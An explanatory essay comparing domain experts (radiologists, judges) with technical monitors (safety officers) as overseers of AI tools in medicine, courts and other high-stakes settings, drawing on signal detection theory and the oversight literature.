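# Who should oversee AI in medicine, courts and other high-stakes settings: domain experts or technical monitors

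## What overseers of AI do and who they might be

Human oversight of AI means assigning people to monitor an AI system in use and intervene to reduce its risks. Hospitals use AI systems to help read scans, courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and public agencies use them to assess benefit claims. These systems make mistakes, so lawmakers in the European Union and elsewhere require human oversight of the riskier ones. It is much less clear who the overseers should be. One candidate is a domain expert, someone qualified in the task that the AI performs or supports, such as a doctor, a judge or a caseworker. The other is a technical monitor, someone trained to detect AI failures who need not be qualified in the task.

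*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital that could use both domain experts and technical monitors. An AI tool analyses head CT scans for acute haemorrhage (fresh bleeding inside the skull). It highlights suspect regions, gives a probability that the patient is bleeding, and can move a worrying scan up the queue or draft a report. A radiologist then reads the scan, assesses the tool's output, and signs a report that other doctors act on. Missing a bleed can delay surgery, and reporting one that isn't there can lead to unnecessary treatment.

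A second group in the same hospital watches the tool over a longer period. It includes senior radiologists who audit past decisions and clinical safety officers who look for drift, a change in a system's inputs, surroundings or accuracy after it goes into use. Gaube and colleagues list clinical risk assessment, audit and incident investigation, and an understanding of how the AI behaves as the skills for this group. They do not list the ability to read a head CT, though the senior radiologists have it. The safety officer is therefore the closest example here of a technical monitor.

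The radiologist does case review, which means checking a single AI output with the power to accept, change or reject it. A decision that departs from the AI's recommendation is called an override. The safety officer does aggregate monitoring, which means tracking a system's behaviour over many cases to find failures that can't be seen in any single case.

| | Radiologist | Safety officer |
|---|---|---|
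| What they see | The scan, the AI's highlights and score, the patient's history and earlier images | Alert rates, error patterns, clusters of overrides, incident reports, processing times |
| When | During each reading, before the report goes out | Every week or month, and after an incident or a software update |
| What they can do | Ignore the output, change the report, get a second opinion, call the surgical team | Press for recalibration or retraining, for limits on which patients the tool serves, or for its suspension |
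| What they are badly placed to see | A pattern spread over many patients | Whether the tool is wrong about today's patient |

Suppose the hospital installs a new scanner and the tool begins to miss small bleeds in its images. The radiologist may correct every miss, but each will look to her like an ordinary slip. The safety officer can see that the misses began the week the scanner was installed, but he can't help the patient who was scanned this morning. If the tool instead mistakes a harmless calcification for blood, the radiologist may spot the error at a glance, while the officer sees it only as part of a monthly rate. Escalation connects the two roles by passing a suspected failure to someone with the knowledge or authority to act on it. For example, a radiologist who keeps overriding the tool for the same reason can report the pattern as well as correct the individual errors.

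Other fields have the same two jobs to fill. In court, the judge who reads a risk score before ruling on parole does case review, and an analyst who compares thousands of scores with what the defendants later did would do aggregate monitoring. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, describes a similar division in hiring. At a 2025 seminar, a working group considering software that matches applicants to jobs separated the review of individual matches from the monitoring of the algorithm's performance, because a bad match for one applicant and long-term discrimination against many are different risks.

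### Four conditions for effective oversight

Giving someone one of these jobs does not guarantee less harm. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the premise that the main purpose of oversight is to mitigate risk. They argue that to do this reliably, a person needs epistemic access, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions. They consider an overseer effective if and only if he or she meets all four conditions.

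Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to decide, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. The radiologist knows the individual case about as well as anyone, since she has the image, the patient's history and years of training. She knows less about the tool and may not realise that it does badly on blurred images or after brain surgery. Seeing its answer first can also influence how she reads the scan. Sterz and colleagues make the same point about judges, arguing that a high risk score acts as an anchor and draws the judge's attention to whatever in the file agrees with it. The safety officer knows the tool's record, but only through logged data. Gaube and colleagues warn that dashboards can rest on incomplete logs, lack clinical detail, or use averages that hide the errors that matter to patients.

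Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference. A mere observer lacks it, and so does someone with what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a real case. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

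The radiologist fully controls her report but has almost no power over the tool. The safety officer's power depends on the hospital's rules. In the process that Gaube and colleagues sketch, the officer reviews emerging patterns, a radiology governance committee limits the tool to certain patient groups, and a clinical lead suspends it. So the officer can change the outcome only if those people listen to him. That may be enough, since Sterz and colleagues accept that the power an overseer needs varies with the setting. But if the hospital is vague about how his findings lead to action, he can see the problem clearly and still be unable to fix it.

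Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and follow through with it, which includes staying attentive. Exhaustion and boredom both undermine it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a job overseeing driverless vehicles that is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. A heavy caseload, interruptions and the end of a night shift threaten the radiologist's self-control, while the officer's is more likely to suffer from watching a dashboard on which nothing happens for months.

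The last condition, fitting intentions, requires that the person wants to reduce the risk while giving due weight to the other interests at stake. People can fail it through bad faith, but ordinary incentives are probably a more common cause. If a hospital asks for a written justification after every override, a radiologist with a long queue has a reason to let doubtful outputs stand. A system that nearly always works also makes people careless, which is one route to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Incentives can also sway the officer, for instance if his department championed the purchase of the tool.

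Effectiveness in this sense comes in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much is enough for a given setting. They also argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so a person who lacks the knowledge or the power to prevent a harm is not morally responsible for preventing it. The example also suggests that whether a person meets the conditions depends on the particular risk. The radiologist can satisfy all four for a missed bleed in the patient before her and fail the first two for drift, while the reverse is true of the safety officer. Whether doctors make effective overseers therefore has no general answer, because it depends on what they are overseeing.

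### Detecting errors as a signal problem

An overseer with the power and the will to act must still notice when something is wrong. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing this step with signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception. Each AI output is either wrong or sound, and the overseer either objects or accepts. Objecting to a wrong output is a hit, accepting a wrong output is a miss, and objecting to a sound output is a false alarm. These terms describe the overseer's performance, not the AI's, so a radiologist who rejects an AI tool's false report of bleeding scores a hit.

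The value of the framework is that it separates two things that people easily confuse. Sensitivity is how well the overseer can tell wrong outputs from sound ones. Response bias, or the criterion, is how much evidence of a problem she needs before she objects. The standard measures of the two are

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where H is the share of wrong outputs to which she objects, F is the share of sound outputs to which she objects, and z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A higher d′ means better discrimination. A lower c means a greater readiness to object.

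In a hypothetical example, the tool processes 1,000 scans and gets 50 of them wrong. One radiologist objects to 40 of the 50 wrong outputs and 95 of the 950 correct ones, so her H is 80% and her F is 10%. Her colleague objects to 45 of the wrong outputs and 190 of the correct ones, so his H is 90% and his F is 20%. He catches more errors, but d′ is 2.12 for both, which means they distinguish good outputs from bad equally well. He catches more because he objects more readily (c is −0.22 for him and +0.22 for her).

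Which of them the hospital should prefer depends on how much harm missed errors and needless objections cause. The colleague's habit catches five more errors but raises 95 more needless objections. That may be worthwhile if a needless objection leads only to a second look and a missed error can kill a patient, but it may not be if every objection holds up the emergency queue.

Overall accuracy is misleading here. The first radiologist makes the right call on 89.5% of the outputs and the second on 80.5%, while someone who accepts everything without looking makes the right call on 95%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that audit recommendations, notes that an overseer's accuracy can change because it has become better at telling right outputs from wrong ones or because it has become more suspicious, and that the two call for opposite remedies. Evaluations of people who work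 with AI also have this problem. They frequently report accuracy and how often the person agrees with the machine, but *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that neither figure shows whether the system's design has changed how much evidence the person requires.

The safety officer also faces a detection problem, because he has to tell a real change in the tool from ordinary fluctuation. At an error rate of 5%, he should expect about 50 errors in 1,000 scans, give or take seven. If the new scanner pushes the rate to 7%, the count rises to about 70, which would rarely happen by chance at the old rate. On a day with 30 scans, the same change raises the expected number of errors from 1.5 to 2.1, and nobody would notice. His threshold matters as much as the radiologist's. If he raised the alarm at 55 errors in 1,000 scans, he would raise a false alarm in about one normal period out of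 four.

All this assumes that someone has established which outputs were wrong. Outputs are judged against a reference label, the answer treated as correct, which domain experts often supply. If the hospital uses the radiologist's signed report as the reference label, the officer's count will leave out any error she approves.

Langer and colleagues use "error" for unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, and they argue that the same analysis covers both. To detect unfairness, however, the overseer must first choose a standard of fairness. A tool might miss bleeds at the same rate in men and women but raise more false alerts about women. Whether that counts as an error depends on which kind of equality the hospital has chosen to prioritize. A radiologist could not detect the disparity from a single scan under any standard.

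### Whether a user can be an overseer

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives a reason to doubt the assumption made so far, that the radiologist is an overseer. Writers on AI often distinguish a human "in the loop" from one "on the loop", and Baum and Laux define the two by cause and effect. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution, as when a system acts only once a human approves. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but they can prevent, modify or override them, as when a system gives a human a short time to veto before it acts.

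Baum and Laux hold that oversight belongs on the loop, meaning that an overseer is systematically prepared and positioned to monitor the system and intervene, but is not a necessary part of each decision. By this definition, a radiologist who must sign every report is part of the decision and not, in that capacity, its overseer, even if signing has become routine. Gaube and colleagues are more permissive and let one person be both user and overseer at once. Their standard example of real-time oversight is a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report for a specific patient.

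The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Baum and Laux also co-authored the permissive framework, and they accept in their own paper that one person may hold both positions, but they deny that signing makes someone an overseer. Under their test, the same radiologist can also be both on the loop and in the loop within the same minute. The tool reorders the queue of scans without anyone's approval and she can change the order back, so she is on the loop for the queue. She is in the loop for the report, which can't go out without her. The safety officer is on the loop throughout, but with a delay, since his interventions change how the tool treats future patients.

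The difference between a gate and a switch matters in practice because they fail in different ways. If the radiologist is absent, no report goes out and the patient waits, whereas if the safety officer is absent, the tool keeps running. The gate fails when the radiologist signs without looking, which is hard to detect from outside because the signature is there either way. The EDPS briefing raises a similar concern without using causal terms: when people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the decision is automated and arrange effective oversight accordingly. On either account, a hospital with a signature on every report has shown that a human took part, but it still has to show that the human was checking.

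Overseers also need independence. Running a process makes a person familiar with it, but Baum and Laux argue that it can also make her lose the critical distance that oversight requires. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates to interview and must also guard against unfair rankings. If the only way to correct unfairness is to invite people whom the software ranks lower, her two duties conflict. A radiologist whose department counts reports per hour faces a similar conflict. Trials in which doctors diagnose with AI advice study the people making the decision, so their results may not apply to someone who monitors it from outside.

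When the tool misses a bleed, the radiologist is often the only person who can catch it before the patient is harmed. If the strict view means she can't be called an overseer, it risks directing attention to people who can act only afterwards. Baum and Laux grant that the person in the loop is sometimes the only plausible overseer. For such cases they suggest placing a structurally independent overseer at another level of the organisation, and designing the system to reveal disagreements between the operator's judgement and independent benchmarks. They do not claim that either measure removes the tension. A doctor who signs off on a decision also does things that have little to do with catching errors. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, lists among the purposes of a human in the loop giving reasons for a decision, respecting the dignity of the person it affects, and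 being accountable for it.

Definitions can also exclude the safety officer. Sterz and colleagues count adjusting a system's parameters as oversight, but they say that monitoring its performance is an additional duty, not part of oversight. By that definition, the officer's charts count as oversight only insofar as they lead to an intervention. The EDPS briefing concentrates on real-time oversight because a person can then still act before an output takes effect. This focus favours the radiologist. Lawyers have mostly left the choice open. In a talk summarised by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, Anne Lauber-Rönsberg of TU Dresden said that overseers under the EU's AI Act can be employees who use the system in their work or external third parties.

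The broad definition, assigned work that combines monitoring with intervention, seems the most useful of these for deciding whom to appoint. It includes the radiologist if the hospital has assigned her to check the tool and given her the training and time to do it, and it includes the safety officer if someone will act on what he finds. The narrower definitions rule out one or the other before anyone has looked at which errors each of them catches.

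## The arguments for domain experts, for technical monitors and for using both

Official guidance mostly assigns AI oversight to domain experts. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization (WHO) all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. The INFORMED framework from Medical Protection, which defends doctors and dentists against claims, also requires a clinician to supervise and validate the AI's outputs and give final sign-off. Governments have written similar rules for public decisions. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) gives the example of Canada, where a human must make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk AI system. Washington State allows some government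 uses of facial recognition only if high-impact decisions get "meaningful human review".

Critics of these rules agree that AI needs oversight. They doubt that a busy professional can provide it one case at a time.

### What a doctor or judge adds

The simplest argument for domain experts is that they know things nobody gave to the system. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review, describes PI-RADSAI, a tool that helps to diagnose prostate cancer from MRI scans. A radiologist sees the tool's assessment and can confirm, change or reject it, using clinical judgement and information about the patient that the algorithm lacks. Some of this information never reaches a computer. Van Voorst (2024), in *Challenges and Limitations of Human Oversight in Ethical Artificial Intelligence Implementation*, reports that hospital staff often sense, and sometimes smell, that something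 is wrong with a patient. She also cites research on nurses who had learned from years of home visits that dirty dishes or unwashed hair can mean a patient needs more help. When video calls replaced the visits, the nurses worried about missing these signs and added contacts to compensate.

Local doctors may also know that their patients differ from the people in the training data. Interviewees in *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* said that developers often use data from high-income countries, so predictions can be biased or clinically irrelevant elsewhere unless a local expert reviews them. One described a model that was 99% accurate but had little practical use. Judges can also have relevant information that a model lacks. For example, a risk score based on age and past convictions doesn't account for an employer telling the court that the defendant starts work on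 Monday.

Extra information can also lead an expert astray. Green warns that discretion opens the way to biased or arbitrary treatment, since it relies on the judgement and morality of whoever exercises it. There is also a statistical difficulty, which grows as the tools improve. Suppose there are only two possible answers, such as bleed or no bleed, and every objection reverses the tool's answer. Let e be the share of cases the tool gets wrong, and let H and F again be the shares of wrong and sound outputs to which the reviewer objects. Review then changes the share of correct decisions by

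eH − (1 − e)F,

which is positive only if H/F is greater than (1 − e)/e. The first radiologist in the earlier example objected to 80% of wrong outputs and 10% of sound ones, a ratio of 8. She would improve a tool that errs in 20% of cases, where the ratio needs to exceed 4. With a tool that errs in 5% of cases it needs to exceed 19, so she would make the results less accurate. She may still be worth having, because a missed bleed can do far more harm than a needless change. At the 5% error rate she does more good than harm if an uncorrected error is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a needless reversal.

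This arithmetic shows how an AI system working alone could outperform doctors who have access to it. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) reports such results for complex medical reasoning tasks, but acknowledges that the tasks do not reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice. If the doctor and the AI work from the same written case, the doctor has no facts that the AI lacks. The results are therefore evidence against the claim that doctors reason better than the tool, but much weaker evidence against the claim that they know more about the patient.

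An accurate output can also be wrong for the person it concerns. A tool might correctly flag a small tumour in a 90-year-old patient who has already decided against surgery. Green sets out the equivalent argument about judges, police officers and social workers. Public policies have ambiguous and conflicting goals, and officials face situations that the rules' writers did not foresee. Discretion lets officials respond to the individual, while an algorithm follows its existing decision rules. Green accepts that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethical and contextual analysis, though he doubts that human oversight works.

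Courts must also treat like cases alike, but every exception for one defendant departs from how the court treated the last one. Green does not think there is an objectively correct balance between rules and discretion, and a technical monitor can't find one by collecting more data. But a monitor could discover patterns that a judge making a careful exception in each case might never notice, such as judges overriding high risk scores more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with similar records.

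Another argument for domain experts is that they can stop a wrong output before it affects the patient. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* calls for clinicians to have enough information and opportunity to intervene, and the power to alter, suspend or reverse the consequences of an AI-mediated decision. But this is of little use if the expert does not examine the output. Van Voorst cites a study of judges who were supposed to read the case file, reach their own conclusion and compare it with the computer's. Under time pressure, they often followed the computer's recommendation without reviewing the file separately.

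Systems that act on their own weaken the timing argument further. *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* discusses agentic systems, which can start actions and use other software over several steps. A clinician who oversees one may need to know its current state, what it has already done, what it will do next and when to stop it. Medical training helps her judge whether a step is safe, but does not help her find out that the system has already taken it.

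The last argument for domain experts concerns their loyalty to patients. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, write that physicians are, and feel, ethically, professionally and legally responsible for what happens to their patients, and that they act as a buffer against harmful AI decisions. An essay published by Bar-Ilan University argues that medicine involves dependence as well as individual choice, since patients are often anxious, confused or impaired and rely on a professional's judgement. It says that notices, privacy rules and remedies after harm are necessary, but that they depend on the patient being well enough to use them.

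Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan and a leading critic of reliance on clinicians, accepts much of this. He writes in *Health AI, System Performance, and Physicians in the Loop* (2024) that patients would probably prefer a doctor who puts their outcome first, even if that makes the whole system less accurate or efficient. Some may also want a human to protect their dignity. The safety officer in the CT example has no patient of his own, and he might reasonably support a new alert threshold that helps a hundred people and harms five, but none of those five would choose him as their only protector.

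Price adds that doctors have their own reasons for wanting control, including job security and prestige. A duty to the patient also does not give doctors the knowledge or power that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for moral responsibility.

### What patients want

The most direct evidence of patients' wishes comes from endoscopy, in which doctors examine the gut with a camera and AI can highlight possible growths. For *Endoscopist and Patients' Values and Preferences on Artificial Intelligence in Endoscopy*, Ahmad, de Groof and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,237 people for the patient side and 476 endoscopists. In the patient survey, 92.3% agreed that the physician should always remain responsible for the decision, and 71.5% agreed strongly. Three quarters also supported AI that helps doctors analyse the images, and only 13.3% said that this use of AI worried them.

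Ahmad and colleagues interpret the 92.3% as a demand for oversight by endoscopists, but the statement was about responsibility for the decision, not about who should monitor the AI. Someone could agree with it and also want a technical team to track the tool's errors. The answers about liability suggest that many people expect the hospital to take some responsibility. When asked who should be liable if an endoscopist using AI makes an error, 45.3% of the patient group chose the endoscopist, 31.6% the hospital and 18.0% the manufacturer. Among the endoscopists, 56.3% chose the endoscopist and only 7.8% the hospital.

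The sample is also odd for this question. Ahmad and colleagues recruited it in English through an online research panel in summer 2023. About half the respondents were aged 30 or under, and only a quarter were current or former gastroenterology patients, although the patients' answers did not differ significantly from the others'. In the introduction, respondents read that AI had increased polyp detection, but they saw no detailed evidence of benefits or harms. The survey is reasonable evidence that people want a doctor in charge, but it provides little evidence of how they would divide the checking or how much longer they would wait for it.

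Members of the public recognise this trade-off when they can answer in their own words. One participant in *Cautious optimism*, a study of public views on medical AI, wanted a human always in the loop in critical domains such as healthcare, but more independence for lower-stakes systems. Another worried about a system deciding without a human, but added, "that is the point of having the system, not so?"

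### The case for monitoring the system

The positive argument for technical monitors is that an AI tool's performance can vary between settings and over time. Price (2026) observes in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that hospitals treat most medical technologies as stable once a regulator has approved them, but that AI is "not a set-it-and-forget-it technology". The same tool can perform differently with different patients, in a hospital with fewer staff to follow up its alerts, or after a software update. Even a perfectly attentive doctor sees too few cases to track these differences, so someone with statistical training, access to the logs and time set aside for the work has to do it.

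In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, Price (2025) also argues that the present governance of medical AI leaves far too much to the provider in the room, after central review by bodies such as the FDA and local review by the hospital. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* gives one of his examples, an algorithm for detecting pneumonia on X-rays that did well at the hospital where its developers built it and failed at others. It had learned to recognise features of the first hospital's physical environment. A doctor elsewhere would have had no obvious way to discover this from one patient's image. She could not have relied on the paperwork either, since fewer than 5% of the AI systems that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020 disclosed the racial make-up of their data.

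Price doubts that clinicians are equipped to catch even visible errors. They have little time, many trained before medical schools taught anything about AI, and automation bias affects their judgement. He thinks some of this can change, and in an interview with Michigan Law he mentions a programme at Michigan Medicine that teaches clinicians what to look for in an AI system. However, training does not give clinicians more time, and it cannot help places that have no clinicians.

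Price's most original point is that a rule designed to protect patients in a well-staffed hospital can deny care to patients where specialists are scarce. AI could be most valuable in those places, for example by allowing a clinic without an ophthalmologist to screen for eye disease. If an ophthalmologist must check every result, the clinic still can't screen without one.

Regulators have also relied on clinicians in a circular way. Price's 2024 chapter describes the FDA's 2022 guidance (since revised) on software that supports clinical decisions. Congress had exempted some of this software from regulation as a medical device, provided it only informs a professional who can evaluate its recommendations. The FDA tried to make that evaluation realistic. For instance, exempt software could not be time-critical, because people would rely on it when rushed, and it could not offer only one recommendation,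 because they would tend to defer to it. Yet the arrangement still assumed a professional with the time, training and inclination to review the options. If she just accepts the top one, neither she nor the regulator has checked it.

Price's long-term proposal is to test AI systems as independent tools, with minimal clinician oversight, in the kinds of settings where people will use them. If a developer tests an eye-screening tool alongside an attentive specialist, the result describes how the two perform together, so a clinic with no specialist can't infer how well the tool will work alone. Once a tool is on the market, experts would audit random samples of its work. Until such a system exists, Price wants hospitals to give clinicians limited and clearly defined roles, specifying, for example, whether they expect a clinician to verify a result's accuracy or to explain it kindly to the patient.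 He also wants hospitals to monitor how clinicians and AI perform together.

The obvious reply is that good average results do not protect a patient whose circumstances the system knows nothing about. A clinic that drops case review loses evidence like the dirty dishes and the employer at the hearing, and an audit next month won't recover it in time. Price could answer that the clinic would otherwise do no screening at all, so the comparison favours the tool. This answer is much weaker for a hospital that already has radiologists.

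A more practical reply is that the monitoring Price wants hardly exists, as his own 2026 article shows. The FDA's database of adverse events records individual failures, not overall performance. Manufacturers submit almost 97% of the reports on medical devices, and five devices account for 98% of the reports about AI between 2010 and 2023. Insurers rarely reimburse continuous monitoring, so poorer hospitals may be unable to afford it and richer ones may see no reason to pay for it. Price suggests that Medicare and Medicaid, the US public insurance programmes, could tie payment for AI to reporting on its performance. If a hospital withdraws its doctors from oversight before anyone funds monitoring, its patients will have neither safeguard.

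### The burden on doctors

Toro-Tobon and colleagues conclude that the current practice of keeping a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. They imagine an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a lump to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the output, the patient may have an unnecessary and possibly harmful procedure. If she overrides it, she must document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy. If she does and the tool turns out to be right, the delay harms the patient and she may be liable.

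The example is persuasive because the endocrinologist has both the skill and the authority to disagree. She is discouraged because disagreeing burdens her more than going along does. In signal detection terms, she may raise her criterion for objecting even though her ability to recognise a cyst has not changed. Neither more medical training nor a course on AI would fix this.

A hospital or legislature could keep the clinician's review of outputs and still put more of the cost of errors on the developer. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* says that hospitals might share liability if they deploy unsafe tools or fail to train staff, and that developers might be liable for a flawed system. The thyroid patient still needs somebody to notice that the lump looks like a cyst. Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that emergency departments often use risk scores developed locally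 and without regulation, and that generative AI in primary care is often unregulated too. In such places the clinician may be the only independent check.

Van Voorst reaches a similar conclusion from fieldwork in hospitals in six countries. Her research project also held roundtables with 121 doctors and nurses and 35 ethicists and software engineers. She gives four reasons why clinicians can't carry the burden of oversight. The first is that doctors who work with an algorithm no longer decide independently of it. Some trust it too much, and others deliberately ignore it after seeing so many false alarms, but it affects their behaviour either way. In a study of four hospitals, van Voorst (2025) discusses how people and machines adjust to each other's signals, which makes it hard to identify who did what.

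Her second reason is that doctors and nurses are trained in medicine, not computing. Current techniques for explaining AI can describe how a system generally works, but she cites research that finds them unreliable for explaining individual decisions. Since the systems keep changing, doctors would need to keep studying them. A Dutch professor of cardiology told her that colleagues attend the training to tick a box while thinking about the next patient.

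The third reason is that hospitals expect AI to speed up work and so leave less time for checking, while the software adds new forms to fill in and false alarms to investigate. The fourth is that younger doctors who trained with AI from the start may have less intuition to compare its answers with than experienced doctors do. *The Misguided Expectations of Human Overseers in AI in Healthcare* (2025) adds that the duty to oversee AI can turn a complex ethical problem into a matter of individual responsibility, even though some clinicians cannot rebut the AI's output.

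Van Voorst's second reason seems weaker than the others. One of her interviewees asks whether anyone expects a weatherman to understand the algorithm that predicts the weather, or holds him responsible when it is wrong. But a weatherman can compare the forecast with the actual weather without understanding the algorithm, and a radiologist can see that the tool has marked a calcification as blood without knowing anything about neural networks. She would need technical knowledge to predict which other scans it will get wrong. The time problem applies to every kind of overseer, since a safety officer with six other duties will not study his charts either. Van Voorst herself calls human oversight crucial, because mistakes may otherwise go unnoticed, but she objects to making overworked professionals responsible for it without giving them the means to do it.

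### Institutions in place of individual overseers

Green's critique covers government in general. He examined 41 policy documents, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. By "human oversight" he means judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a specific prediction or decision, which is close to case review. He finds two flaws in the policies. First, he reads the evidence as showing that people can't reliably do what the policies ask of them. Second, if lawmakers permit an algorithm on the condition that a human checks it, and the human can't, they have made a faulty tool look acceptable. The vendor and the agency can then blame the caseworker for the tool's mistakes.

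HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026) summarises a similar argument about healthcare by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues in *The Lancet*. They call the human in the loop "symbolic reassurance" because time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce review to cursory approval.

Green wants to replace reliance on individual overseers with a two-stage process that an agency must complete before it adopts an algorithm. In the first stage, the agency must justify its choice in writing. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights, is poorly suited to the decision or is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it, even with a human overseer. The agency must also show that the proposed form of oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification, which the public must review and approve before the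 agency can use the algorithm. For example, a court that wanted to introduce a risk score would have to show that its judges decide better with the score than without it. The policies Green criticises would require only that a judge make the final decision.

The process puts the burden of proof on those who want the tool, but it takes place before the tool is in use. Price recounts that AI systems that predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, became much less accurate when the coronavirus pandemic changed hospital populations in 2020. A hospital could have had good reasons to approve a tool in 2019 and found it failing a year later, so prior approval needs to be combined with monitoring.

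It also gives the individual nobody to turn to. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* argues that patients should be able to identify who remains answerable for a consequential decision, ask that person to meaningfully reconsider it, and obtain a remedy for avoidable harm. A public vote on an algorithm provides none of these. Green could accept this point, since he wants agencies to prove that human oversight works, not to abandon it altogether.

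These critics share a target but differ in their concerns and proposals. Price wants some AI systems to operate without a specialist, while Green would forbid governments to use some systems at all. Toro-Tobon and colleagues worry about who bears the risk, and van Voorst about workload and lost skills. None of the four proposes giving all oversight to people without professional training in the task. Price's spot-checkers are "experts", and auditing a diagnosis requires someone who knows what a correct one looks like. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Medicine* proposes that independent professional credentialing organisations monitor higher-risk systems after they reach the market, much as they certify and recertify doctors. Doctors could do much of this institutional oversight.

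The case for a technical monitor, such as a safety officer, has to rest on what the monitor can do with data from many patients. Evidence that a tired radiologist misses AI errors does not show that a safety officer would find them.

### Making the organisation responsible for both

In a 2026 commentary, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen name four conditions a human needs to oversee medical AI well: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations, and the practical ability to intervene (Duke Health, *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*). They want organisations to build these conditions into every stage from procurement to decommissioning, rather than depend on individual vigilance.

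In the CT example, the hospital would have work to do before the radiologist opened any scans. When buying the tool, it could demand error rates for patients like its own. It could then reduce the number of scans per shift to leave time for checking, and decide in advance who may suspend the tool at night. The safety officer would supply some of the knowledge the radiologist lacks, and the radiologist would tell the officer about errors that the officer's logs don't record. The position therefore leads naturally to using both roles, although the four conditions alone don't determine who should fill those roles.

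The conditions overlap with the four from Sterz and colleagues, but none of them clearly matches fitting intentions. Knowledge corresponds to epistemic access, authority and practical ability together correspond roughly to causal power, and time supports attention. The endocrinologist with the suspicious cyst could have all the knowledge, time, authority and ability she needs and still accept the output because overriding it exposes her to blame. Unless "authority" includes some protection for those who use it, a hospital could provide all four and still get too few overrides.

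A monitor could also help her by measuring how often specialists are wrong when they override the tool. Suppose the hospital's records contain 400 lumps that the tool flagged as suspicious and a specialist judged benign, and 8 of them turned out to be cancer. The endocrinologist could tell her patient that the risk in such cases has been about 2%, and she could cite that figure, not just her own opinion, if anyone questioned the override. The figure would be reliable only if the hospital had followed up the patients whose alerts its doctors dismissed. Producing it requires both roles, because the specialists supply the judgements and the monitor connects them with what happened later.

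Some advocates of using both want one person to have both kinds of knowledge. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* examines a partly autonomous tool for prostate MRI. The tool sends uncertain scans for manual review. If the image quality is poor or the output doesn't match the scan, the user overrides the tool, passes the case to a radiologist and records the reason. Local staff also monitor the tool's performance. The paper argues that anyone with oversight duties must understand both the AI system and the prostate MRI workflow. This is close to a hybrid role, and it demands more than appointing a radiologist and a technician who talk to each other.

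Combining the roles has wider support than the debate about clinicians in the loop might suggest. The WHO, which Toro-Tobon and colleagues list among the advocates of clinician review, also wants more continuous monitoring with real-world data. According to Price, it warns that this will require significant investment in collecting and labelling the data. Domain experts would probably have to do much of that labelling. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, also want clinicians to stay accountable and hospitals to monitor the systems continuously. *Beyond Automation* says organisations must also provide routes for escalation and audit, and warns that without such conditions the machine may still lead the process in practice, even with a human formally in the loop.

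The main objection to using both is cost. Duke and Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, whose collaboration produced the four conditions, are large academic centres. Price told Michigan Law that well-funded places like these will be able to put the most effort into designing good systems, and that the problem is everyone else. A rural clinic may have no specialist to assess outputs, so requiring both roles there could mean having no AI, and perhaps no screening. Even in hospitals that can afford both, the radiologist may check less carefully if she assumes the officer will catch the tool's mistakes, while he may assume that she already has.

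### Where the answer depends on evidence

Part of this disagreement is about values. No experiment can establish whether a defendant is entitled to a human judge, or how far a doctor may put her own patient ahead of better average outcomes across all patients. But most of the practical recommendations also rest on claims that research can test.

If doctors and judges under ordinary workloads catch most wrong outputs and overturn few sound ones, Price and Green's main premise is false. If they don't, the remedy depends on the reason. More time would help a doctor who is too rushed to look at the scan, but not one facing an error that no single scan reveals. The case for technical monitors holds only if they can detect failures early enough to protect later patients, without assuming that the reports they are supposed to check are correct. Using both is worth the money only if the two roles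 catch different errors or each makes the other better at the job. Whether Price's spot checks would work depends on how often serious errors occur and how many a sample would miss.

Van Voorst's younger doctors will spend their whole careers working with AI. If they never develop the independent judgement that makes a second opinion useful, the case for domain experts will be weaker in twenty years than it is now.

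## How well doctors catch wrong AI outputs

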